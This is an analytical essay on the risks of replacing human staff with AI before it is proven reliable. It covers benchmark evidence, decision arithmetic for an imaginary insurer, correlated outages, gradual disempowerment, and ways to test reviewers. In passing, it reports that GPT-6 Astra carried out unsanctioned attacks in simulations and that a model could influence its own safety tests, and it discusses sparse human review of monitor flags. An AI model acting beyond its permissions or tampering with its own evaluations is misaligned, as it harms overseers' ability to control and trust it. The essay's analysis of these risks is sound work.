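The Zero Energy result is weaker evidence for replacing staff than it seems. A system that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. All 12 runs also targeted the same network, whereas insurance claims vary. And an attacker who fails can usually try again. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on a wider range of hacking challenges and reports smaller gains. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the "elite" class.

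Progress also looks slower in *TasteVal* when measured by the quality of the final result, which has doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models became roughly half as efficient. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, but the drop would matter if it is real, because many jobs, including claims handling, lack a quick and accurate score.

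Tests closer to real work give less impressive results. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. One of the six was GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just beaten Zero Energy 12 times out of 12.

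### Fifty steps at 99%

Long tasks are hard partly because small errors add up. Suppose settling a complicated claim takes 50 steps, and the system gets each step right 99% of the time. If one mistake doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance of getting all 50 steps right is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

| Each step right | All 50 steps right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

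The same arithmetic strengthens the case for moving early. A model whose success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.9% goes from almost never finishing the job to almost always finishing it. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy every time and its successors did not.

Real errors are rarely independent. In the extreme case, the system settles 99 claims in 100 perfectly, but misreads the policy at the start of the other one and gets every step wrong. It is still right on 99% of steps, but it now settles 99% of claims correctly instead of 60%. People or software can also correct errors along the way. If a check after each step catches nine in ten mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate rises from 60% to 95%. That works only if the checker, which may be a second AI model, doesn't make the same mistakes as the system.

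There is good evidence that agents' successes and failures cluster by task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets. An insurer could therefore test an agent many times on each type of claim, hand over the types it always handles successfully, and keep people for the rest. Rerunning a failed claim would be less useful, because it would probably fail again.

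Another analysis that Zhao cites found that requiring four successes in four runs makes the 50% time horizon about 2.3 times shorter. Time horizons doubled about every seven months in METR's original trend and have doubled about every four months more recently. If both measures kept improving at either rate, the stricter measure would be only about five to nine months behind. However, four successes in a row is a low standard for a department that settles thousands of claims.

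Researchers disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure changes as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. An agent that finishes half of all one-hour tasks would then finish a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord later argued instead, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk falls over time. Zhao shows that a plot of success against task length isn't enough to tell whether the risk falls, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The risk can seem to fall because agents tend to fail early on the harder tasks, so the tasks still in progress are mostly easier ones.

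In studies of long tasks, agents tend to get worse as they go. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. In *Staying on Task* (2026), the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 55% as the researchers made the same kind of artificial task 32 times longer. The models seemed to understand the task but lost their place in the material. A trial on short claims may therefore overstate how well a system will handle long ones.

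### Knowing which answers are wrong

An insurer could manage with ten handlers if the system flagged the claims it was likely to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested this ability separately from calibration. A system that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every claim is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the handlers decide which claims to check. Recent models have generally become better at separating their successes from their failures on customer-service tasks, but not on open-ended assistant tasks, where some of the newest were worse than their predecessors.

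The study also found that many models still gave different results when researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models broke the rules of customer-service tasks much less often, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came before GPT-6 Astra, so the results may understate what systems could do by December 2026. But a stronger model can still be worse in some respects. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

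### More code, fewer releases

Software development shows how a large gain on one task can shrink before it reaches customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Those who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in the three months after their release did not.

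Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to work people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two matter equally at some stage of production, 180% more AI output with no extra human effort would raise what that stage produces by about 24%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

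A manager who sees the 180% figure might conclude that a third of the developers could do the same work. But if review and release are the bottleneck, dismissing the people who do them would reduce output. The study compared people who chose to adopt AI with people who had not, so some of the difference may have other causes. It could also measure quality only indirectly. The bottleneck may ease as AI takes over more of the later stages. Until then, faster coding is poor evidence that a company needs fewer people to ship software.

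### Cut now or wait a year?

Suppose the imaginary insurer can dismiss its handlers now or keep them for a year while it tests the system. The figures are invented and could be in millions of dollars. Dismissing them now saves S = 10 in wages but loses E = 4 to extra errors during the year. If the insurer does this and the system is still not good enough after a year, it must also spend K = 30 on rebuilding. Waiting avoids both the errors and the rebuilding, and the insurer can still dismiss the handlers after the year if the system proves good enough.

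Let p be the chance that the system will be good enough after a year. Cutting now pays only if

S − E > (1 − p)K

With these figures, 6 must exceed 30(1 − p), so p must be above 80%.

The insurer may decide differently if customers bear half the cost of the errors. It then counts E as 2, and its threshold drops to about 73%. At p = 77%, the insurer expects to gain 1.1 by cutting now, while the insurer and its customers together expect to lose 0.9. The threshold falls further if the insurer would rather keep a bad system than rebuild. If keeping it would cost the insurer only 15, because customers bear most of the harm, the insurer would cut at any p above 47%.

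The value of p can't be read from a benchmark trend, because it depends on how reliably the system will do this particular job by a given date. Executives have tended to forecast more AI job cuts than actually happened, and overestimating p can turn an expected gain into a loss. A board that puts p at 85% expects to gain 1.5 by cutting now, but if the true chance is 60%, the cut will lose 6 on average.

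Fast progress raises p, which favors cutting staff now, but it also shortens the wait for an answer, which favors waiting. If three months of testing would settle the matter, cutting now saves only 2.5 in wages and causes 1 in errors, while rebuilding still costs 30, so the threshold rises to 95%. A board that is sure the system will be ready by spring loses little by keeping its staff until then. Waiting is much harder to justify when the answer is two years away.

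| Change to the example | Cutting now pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| The insurer ignores customers' half of the error cost | 73% |
| The wait lasts three months | 95% |
| The wait lasts two years | 60% |
| The system makes fewer errors than the staff (E = −4) | 53% |
| The insurer keeps some experienced staff (S = 8, K = 12) | 67% |

### When waiting costs more

Waiting may have costs besides wages. A competitor with lower costs could charge less and take customers, and the insurer has to pay for the system during testing. If these further costs total W, cutting staff now pays when S − E + W exceeds (1 − p)K. A board that puts p at 60% should wait unless W is more than 6. If W is more than 24, the insurer should cut staff now, however doubtful the system is.

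Boards can easily overestimate W because many of the costs attributed to waiting come from not using AI, and an insurer can use AI without dismissing anyone. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience at once. A company facing attackers with such tools has good reason to adopt AI defences immediately, but not to dismiss its security team.

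The case for early replacement is strongest where people are less reliable than the system. If the system would settle more claims correctly than the handlers do, every month of delay harms customers. E is then negative, and if the errors avoided are worth 4, the threshold drops to 53%. The system might still not be good enough, for example if it fails on the unusual claims that follow a hailstorm. If the errors avoided in a year are worth more than 20, cutting staff now is worthwhile whatever the value of p.

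An insurer that ignores half the benefit to its customers would require p to be above 60% in this case, not 53%, and so might keep the worse option for too long. But a board can know its people are less reliable than the system only if somebody has tested both on the same work. If that comparison included rare and hard cases, the board has already done most of the testing that waiting was supposed to allow.

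The insurer could also dismiss fewer people, keeping enough experienced handlers to train newcomers. Suppose this reduces the saving from 10 to 8 and the rebuilding cost from 30 to 12, with the same cost of errors. The smaller cut is then better than waiting if p is above 67%, and the full cut is better than the smaller one only if p is above 89%.

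## Could premature deployment cause a catastrophe?

When the imaginary insurer's system goes wrong, its customers suffer but other insurers carry on. Premature deployment could cause a catastrophe only if many organisations were in the insurer's position at once, doing work that people can't go without for long. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. Dependence: essential services come to rely on AI before anyone has shown that it is reliable.
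2. Shared failure: many organisations use the same few systems, so they fail together.
3. Lost fallback: the people who could take over have gone, or can't take over in time.
4. Runaway harm: the damage spreads faster than organisations can rebuild their human capacity.

All four must hold for the same services at the same time. If each had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

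Researchers disagree about how bad a disaster has to be to count as a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for disasters that affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and "existential" for those from which humanity could never fully recover. A 2026 survey of AI experts counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. A chain of failed deployments could pass the survey's financial threshold and still be far from existential.

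### Do essential services depend on unproven AI?

The best-documented automation failures concern pay, benefits and customer service. A wrongly stopped benefit can ruin a family, but a country can survive weeks of payroll errors more easily than weeks without water or electricity. There is much less public evidence that utilities or hospitals have replaced staff with AI.

A hospital may come to depend on AI indirectly, through the software it runs. By April 2026, about a third of code changes had no human reviewer at the company whose 802 developers doubled their output with AI. A hospital that ran such a company's software would depend on AI-written code that no person had read, even if it had never bought an AI system. However, that company saw no sudden drop in quality, and a careful hospital tests new software before relying on it.

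Depending on an AI is also not premature if it has proved more reliable than the people it replaced. The first premise is therefore partly true today, and is likely to become truer if firms keep cutting staff because they expect AI to do the work.

### Many organisations, few systems

Suppose that 100 insurers each have a system that is unusable on one day in a hundred. If the failures are unrelated, ten or more insurers will be without a system on the same day about once in 36,000 years. If all 100 use the same provider, they will all lose their systems at once on three or four days a year. In both cases, an average of one insurer a day is without a system, so a regulator who looked only at averages would see no difference.

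The largest shared failure so far involved ordinary security software. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them one at a time. About 97% were working again six days later. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

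People coped mostly by doing things the old way. Airport staff wrote boarding passes by hand, British doctors' surgeries went back to paper, and hospitals postponed operations that could wait. These methods worked because the staff were still there and knew what to do.

AI providers have had shorter failures. A routine update disrupted ChatGPT for more than ten hours in June 2025. That November, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude. Customers who had bought a second AI service as a backup would have found that both relied on Cloudflare.

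On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States. According to *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and Grok's developer blamed a failure at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* (CircleID) reports that the providers had identified no common cause, so it is unclear whether the timing was a coincidence.

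| Outage | What stopped working | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | Most back within six days |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT, for many users | More than 10 hours |
| November 2025 | Many websites, including ChatGPT and Claude | About 3 hours for most |
| 3 September 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | From about half an hour to 3.5 hours |
| 23 November 2026 | Many Claude models at once | 1 hour 18 minutes |

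The last of these, recorded in IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), is more typical. Complaint counts don't show how much work stopped during an AI outage, but most customers could probably wait a few hours or use something else. More worryingly, the September failure hit Claude Code and Codex, two widely used programming tools, on the same morning. Engineers who rely on such tools to repair software could lose them when they have the most to repair.

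Shared errors may be harder to notice than an outage, because every organisation's system keeps running and gives the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. An insurer that uses one company's model to check another's therefore gets less protection than it might expect.

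The premise that failures will be shared is the best supported of the four. Sharing a provider also has advantages, because the provider can repair a fault once for everybody, and a large provider can afford better engineers than 100 separate insurers can. Sharing perhaps makes failures rarer for each customer, but it also makes them larger.

### Could people take over in time?

An outage does serious harm only if the system stays unusable for longer than people can safely do without the service, and staff can't take over within that time.

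An insurer's customers might manage for a month without a settlement, so if its AI system is down for four hours, it doesn't matter much that rebuilding the claims department would take a year. Callers to an emergency call centre can wait only minutes, so the centre needs people who can take over at once, however rarely the system fails.

Canada's payroll and Waymo's stalled cars show that a fallback can be missing or too small. Industry-wide staff cuts would make this worse, because insurers that are all short of claims handlers can't hire them from each other. But many organisations still had workable manual methods during the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, and EU rules already require financial firms to plan how they would stop using important suppliers. Some organisations have lost their fallback, but nobody has measured how common this is.

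Runaway harm is the weakest premise, because organisations rarely have to rebuild their human capacity before they can recover. The provider usually repairs the system first, and organisations may also be able to return to an earlier version or switch to a competitor. The damage could grow faster than these remedies could contain it only if most suitable AI systems were unusable or untrustworthy for months. That could happen if many models shared a serious flaw or if a war cut off their data centres, but it has not happened yet.

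A system that gives wrong answers can cause harm for much longer than one that stops working. Robodebt, for example, ran for more than three years before the government stopped relying on averages. When a system gives wrong answers, D includes the time it takes people to notice, and premature deployment lengthens that time by removing the people who would have noticed. Undetected errors are therefore a more plausible route to catastrophe than a blackout. But they would also have to be severe, and severe errors in essential services tend to be easy to notice.

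To cause a catastrophe, harm must also spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a common weakness, which makes several services fail together, from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. If 100 insurers misjudge hail damage in the same way, the total loss may be enormous, but the water supply is unaffected. A cascade needs links between services, such as a communications failure that delays the repair of a power line. It can stop if the next service has backup equipment or people who can work without the failed one.

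Each documented case of premature deployment so far has affected a single company, agency or national programme. Some people suffered terribly, but the surrounding institutions kept working, and most of the failures were eventually corrected or contained. The CrowdStrike outage was worldwide, but it was not a case of premature deployment and was largely over within a week.

### The right to stop, without an alternative

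A catastrophe could also develop slowly, without a sudden failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that people influence economies and governments both by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' labour has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, even when no election is near.

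If AI does the work, this second kind of influence weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens less, and workers whom a firm can replace gain little by striking. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms and governments in this direction, because those that insist on human involvement get outcompeted. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to resist in others, as when rich AI companies shape the laws that might have restrained them. In the worst case, people permanently lose the ability to direct society or even to secure what they need to live.

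Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism, "anticipatory disinvestment", that is almost the same as an anticipatory cut. People and firms expect AI to take over a task, so they invest less in learning or teaching it, and the shortage of skill makes automation "more likely and necessary". A self-fulfilling capability claim might look like this across a whole society.

The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe mostly assumes that AI really does become better than people. The danger is that people lose influence, which could happen faster with excellent AI than with poor AI. Premature deployment could bring the transition forward, but preventing premature deployment would not solve the problem.

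Sienicki and Sienicki explain how control could fade without anyone formally giving it up. An organisation may keep the legal authority to switch a system off, and physical access to the switch, but be unable to use them without stopping important services. Control therefore depends on whether delegation remains "reversible in practice". The Canadian government was in this position on a small scale with Phoenix.

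They caution that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, and that failing to recover within some period doesn't prove that people never could. They give no probabilities. Canada could rebuild its pay staff, at great expense, and the same may be true of most functions that societies hand to AI.

The slow and sudden routes can also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a single event triggers a catastrophe. On this account, organisations' gradual loss of the ability to work without AI would matter little until something like a long computing failure left them all without it at once.

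### Wouldn't people and institutions adapt?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat society as too passive, because they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Workers displaced by earlier machines rioted, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Professionals who lose their jobs to AI may be better organised than the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811. Countries with different laws and labour markets are also unlikely to make the same mistake at the same speed.

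This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment will happen smoothly everywhere, but a weaker reason for comfort. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and expects serious social conflict, which can itself do damage. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of the objection by arguing that AI would weaken the means people use to resist. Neither side has evidence from a society that has come close to disempowerment.

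Institutions have learned to manage other dangerous technologies. Sienicki and Sienicki mention aviation, nuclear energy and medicine, which developed standards and regulators, but note that past success doesn't show that institutions will adapt to AI in time. Electricity is perhaps the best comparison, because modern life depends on it. Hospitals keep generators, and operators practise restarting the grid after a blackout. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, nearly everyone had it back by the next morning.

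Much of that competence came from failures that societies survived. After a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, the United States replaced its voluntary grid reliability standards with mandatory ones. Societies may learn to manage AI in the same way, and the local failures described so far give regulators plenty to learn from.

Dependence on AI is harder to manage than dependence on electricity for two reasons. A power cut is obvious, but an AI system can give wrong answers while appearing to work normally. A hospital can also buy a generator in advance, whereas its backup for an AI system may be a skilled person, who needs a salary and regular practice. Dependence on electricity is manageable largely because people pay for spare capacity they hope never to use, but many firms that replace staff with AI are trying to save the money that such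 backup would require.

### Who judges AI that does AI research?

The pattern is most troubling inside AI companies. Suppose a developer concludes that its AI can do AI research and review new models for safety, and lets go most of the researchers and reviewers who could have judged whether that was true. The developer would then rely on AI to build the next system, test it and decide whether the tests were good enough. An insurer that made this mistake would hear from angry customers, but a flawed safety review might cause no complaints until a dangerous model was already in use.

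Developers are openly working towards automated research. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to have AI that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and as a full AI researcher by March 2028. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system announced in 2025 that combines a language model with automatic scoring, improved components used to train AI. Sienicki and Sienicki think such results show that AI can do useful research in some settings, but not that it can choose important problems, design suitable tests or keep improving itself without people.

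Developers may use a model to help evaluate that same model, as Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Anthropic's staff had used the model to debug the software for evaluating it, and the company warned that a model with harmful aims could influence its own tests this way. Anthropic also asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and none thought so. This survey worked as a check because the company still employed people who knew the job.

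Critics disagree about whether AI can safely take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that an AI capable of making more powerful AI safe would itself be too dangerous to trust. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful. He thinks conceptual argument, where even experts struggle to agree on what is right, is harder to automate safely than experimental work, where people can check the results.

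Recent evidence suggests that models' ability to do research and their ability to judge it can improve at different speeds. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. An organisation without staff who could judge the designs might have accepted them.

AI reviewers could still make AI research safer. They can read far more code than people can, and software can check some results, such as mathematical proofs, without anyone having to trust the model that wrote them. A sensible approach is to have AI and people review the same work, measure what each misses, and reduce human review only where the measurements support it. So far there is evidence that AI helps with research and review, but no evidence that a developer has given up the people able to judge the results,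 so this danger remains hypothetical.

### How worried are experts about overreliance?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations continue as they are and once assuming cost-effective safety measures.

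"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth of 24 risks when the experts each chose the three that concerned them most, but only 20th by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their expertise, or care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. One expert feared that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and is extremely hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it. Another gave a milder example, lawyers citing cases that AI had invented.

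Even with cost-effective safety measures, the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. However, the threshold for catastrophic financial harm was fairly low. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. On the same scale, the $5.4 billion estimate for the CrowdStrike outage would count as "severe", one level below catastrophic.

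The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge:

- The participants were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.
- Some experts nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America.
- The severity scale suits sudden, countable harms better than gradual ones, which may have pushed overreliance down the ranking.
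- The survey took place before the stronger models of 2026.

The overreliance category also fits premature deployment poorly, because it mostly covers users who trust a chatbot too much, become emotionally attached to it or follow its advice in an emergency. An institution that has dismissed the staff who could take over from its AI systems falls only partly under overreliance. It also falls partly under "loss of human agency" and "multi-agent risks", which include cascading failures. The ranking of 20th and the 5% figure are therefore weak evidence that premature deployment is a minor or a large danger, respectively. A more useful survey would ask experts about each premise separately, starting with how long particular services could run if their AI systems were unavailable for a month.

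## What are the early signs, and how can they be tested?

Premature deployment can show signs before it does much harm. The table lists nine, roughly in the order they appear. In the last column, "audit" means that auditors or other official investigators documented the sign in a real case, "experiment" means that researchers produced the effect under controlled conditions, and "judgement" means that the sign is a reasonable but untested inference.

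| Sign | What it measures | Why it comes early | How it can mislead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch: savings booked before testing | Whether the budget assumes that the system works | Organisations set budgets before they have software | Sound projects also need budgets | Audit |
| Before launch: a cancelled pilot | Whether managers will give up evidence to keep a date | A pilot is the first contact with real work | The same system may already have proved itself on similar work | Audit |
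| Before launch: a readiness score nobody can trace | Whether evidence supports the reports that decision-makers see | Managers report readiness before they have results | A traceable score can still count the wrong things | Audit |
| At launch: staff leaving before parallel running ends | Whether the people needed for a comparison will still be there | Notice periods start months ahead | People also leave for ordinary reasons | Audit |
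| At launch: no tested way back | Whether fallback capacity exists in practice | A drill is possible before anything fails | A drill is easier than an emergency | Audit |
| After launch: a growing queue of exceptions | Whether staff can keep up with cases the system can't finish | Delays build up before most people complain | Queues shrink if staff approve cases unread | Audit |
| After launch: overturned appeals | How often an independent look reverses a decision | Appeals come before lawsuits and inquiries | Few people appeal, and they may have the strongest cases | Audit |
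| After launch: an override rate near zero | How often reviewers change the system's decisions | The figure is available within weeks | An excellent system also needs few overrides | Judgement, though experiments show over-trust |
| After launch: fewer people able to do the task unaided | The size of the fallback capacity | Skill fades before an emergency reveals the loss | Job titles and certificates can hide lost skill | Judgement, plus simulator tests of pilots |

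Most of the audit evidence comes from one project, Canada's Phoenix pay system. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada also found that the warnings had so little effect partly because the department's most senior official could get information about the project only from the executives running it. A list of signs is therefore of little use unless someone outside the project looks at it.

The evidence for growing queues is better. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

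These signs will also appear in some deployments that go well. Suppose that 30 deployments in 100 go wrong, and that managers booked savings before testing in 80% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. The sign then appears in 24 bad deployments and 28 good ones, so a deployment that shows it has a 46% chance of going wrong. That risk justifies running a test but is a weak basis for cancelling the project.

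We found no validated set of early signs, though one may exist. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) treats the override rate and the accuracy of overrides as core indicators of well-placed trust, but proposes no thresholds, partly because many systems don't record which human action reversed which AI output. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests adding escalation rates and near misses, based on judgement. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) built a checklist and a set of measures with academic and industrial partners and tried them in training sessions. The sessions could show whether people could use the checklist, but not whether it prevents failures. To validate a set of signs, researchers would have to record them at many organisations at the time of deployment decisions, including organisations that later did well.

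### Why the usual measures fail

Users can be badly wrong about how well an AI tool works, which matters because asking them is the easiest way to judge it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers had expected it to reduce the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%.

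The programmers recorded the times themselves, so they knew how long each task had taken. But they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe for a single task. Claims handlers would have the same difficulty if a manager asked whether the system saved time.

The 19% figure is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part. An organisation that delays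 its own comparison by a year may likewise find that nobody wants to work without AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because everyone used AI, the result shows how much better the newer model was at this task, but not how much either model adds to what a person can do alone.

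People still report large gains from AI in surveys. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about theirs. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, perhaps because they spent some of the time on tasks that had not been worth doing before. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains in value. It could see the finished work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. A study of 802 developers by He et al. avoided part of this problem by taking AI use from 28 months of software records.

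Other common measures have their own faults. Hong reports that the two models that led Epoch AI's capability index still fell short of its standard for employees. Recorded errors can fall while real ones rise. Asking handlers whether they trust the system doesn't help much either. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, so a handler may distrust the system and still approve everything by the end of the day.

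The presence of a reviewer doesn't prove much either. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from Anthropic's published figures that automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. These two numbers don't show how many real problems get past the monitors and filters, which might be catching nearly everything important.

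### What do reviewers catch?

An override rate near zero is just as ambiguous. If the imaginary insurer's system gets 10% of claims wrong and handlers catch 95% of the errors, they should override about 9.5% of its decisions. If they override only 0.5%, either the system now makes very few errors or the handlers have largely stopped checking its decisions.

Planted errors can settle the question. Airport security services use this method when they add images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. At the insurer, it could work like this:

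1. Someone outside the claims department writes 100 wrong decisions, modelled on errors that earlier checks found.
2. Over four weeks, the tester slips them into the handlers' queue, along with 100 decisions already known to be right. At 1,200 claims a day, about one claim in 240 contains a planted error.
3. The handlers know that the test is going on but not which claims belong to it, and the software stops any planted decision before it reaches a customer.
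4. The tester counts the planted errors that handlers caught and the correct decisions that they wrongly changed.

If the handlers catch 20 of the 100, their catch rate is probably between 13% and 29%. The insurer can then use its error log to estimate the system's real error rate. If the log shows errors in 2% of claims and handlers catch a fifth of all errors, the real rate is about 10%, or between 7% and 15% given the uncertainty in the catch rate.

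This calculation assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones, which is hard to check. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. For the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would have overstated the reviewers' ability.

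Litvak did not count false alarms, but an insurer should, because a handler who rejects every decision will catch every planted error. Gan and Gan (2026) model this effect mathematically in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In their model, reviewers who are out of practice catch 21.5% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate and 50.6% at a 20% rate, with no gain in skill.

Researchers can also test how far people defer to a machine by planting wrong suggestions. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong.

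### Doing the work again without AI

Planted errors test only the reviewers, so the system needs a separate test. Handlers can settle a random sample of all claims again, flagged or not, without seeing the system's decisions. Where the two answers differ, a senior handler decides which is right without knowing which came from the system. If the insurer simply assumed the handlers were right, it would count their mistakes as the system's.

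One handler who gets through 30 claims a day can finish a blind sample of 400 in less than three weeks. If the system got 40 of them wrong, its true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track random samples of AI-generated work in a similar way, recording what kind of human review each item had, how serious any defects were and how long people took to discover them. Recording that time is useful because defects should take longer to discover as checkers leave.

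*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that thorough testing of agents costs more than most organisations can afford. Redoing the claim partly solves the first problem, because the handler doesn't start from the system's answer. But an agent could settle a claim correctly and also alter another customer's policy, so the tester needs to check every record the agent changed.

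A blind sample covers only one period. For a continuing comparison, the insurer could send a random 5% of new claims to handlers working without the system. That is 60 claims a day, or about 15,000 a year, and would take two people working full-time. Their results would show how well people currently do the job, even after the supplier updates the software or the claims change. The work would also keep some handlers in practice, especially if they take turns.

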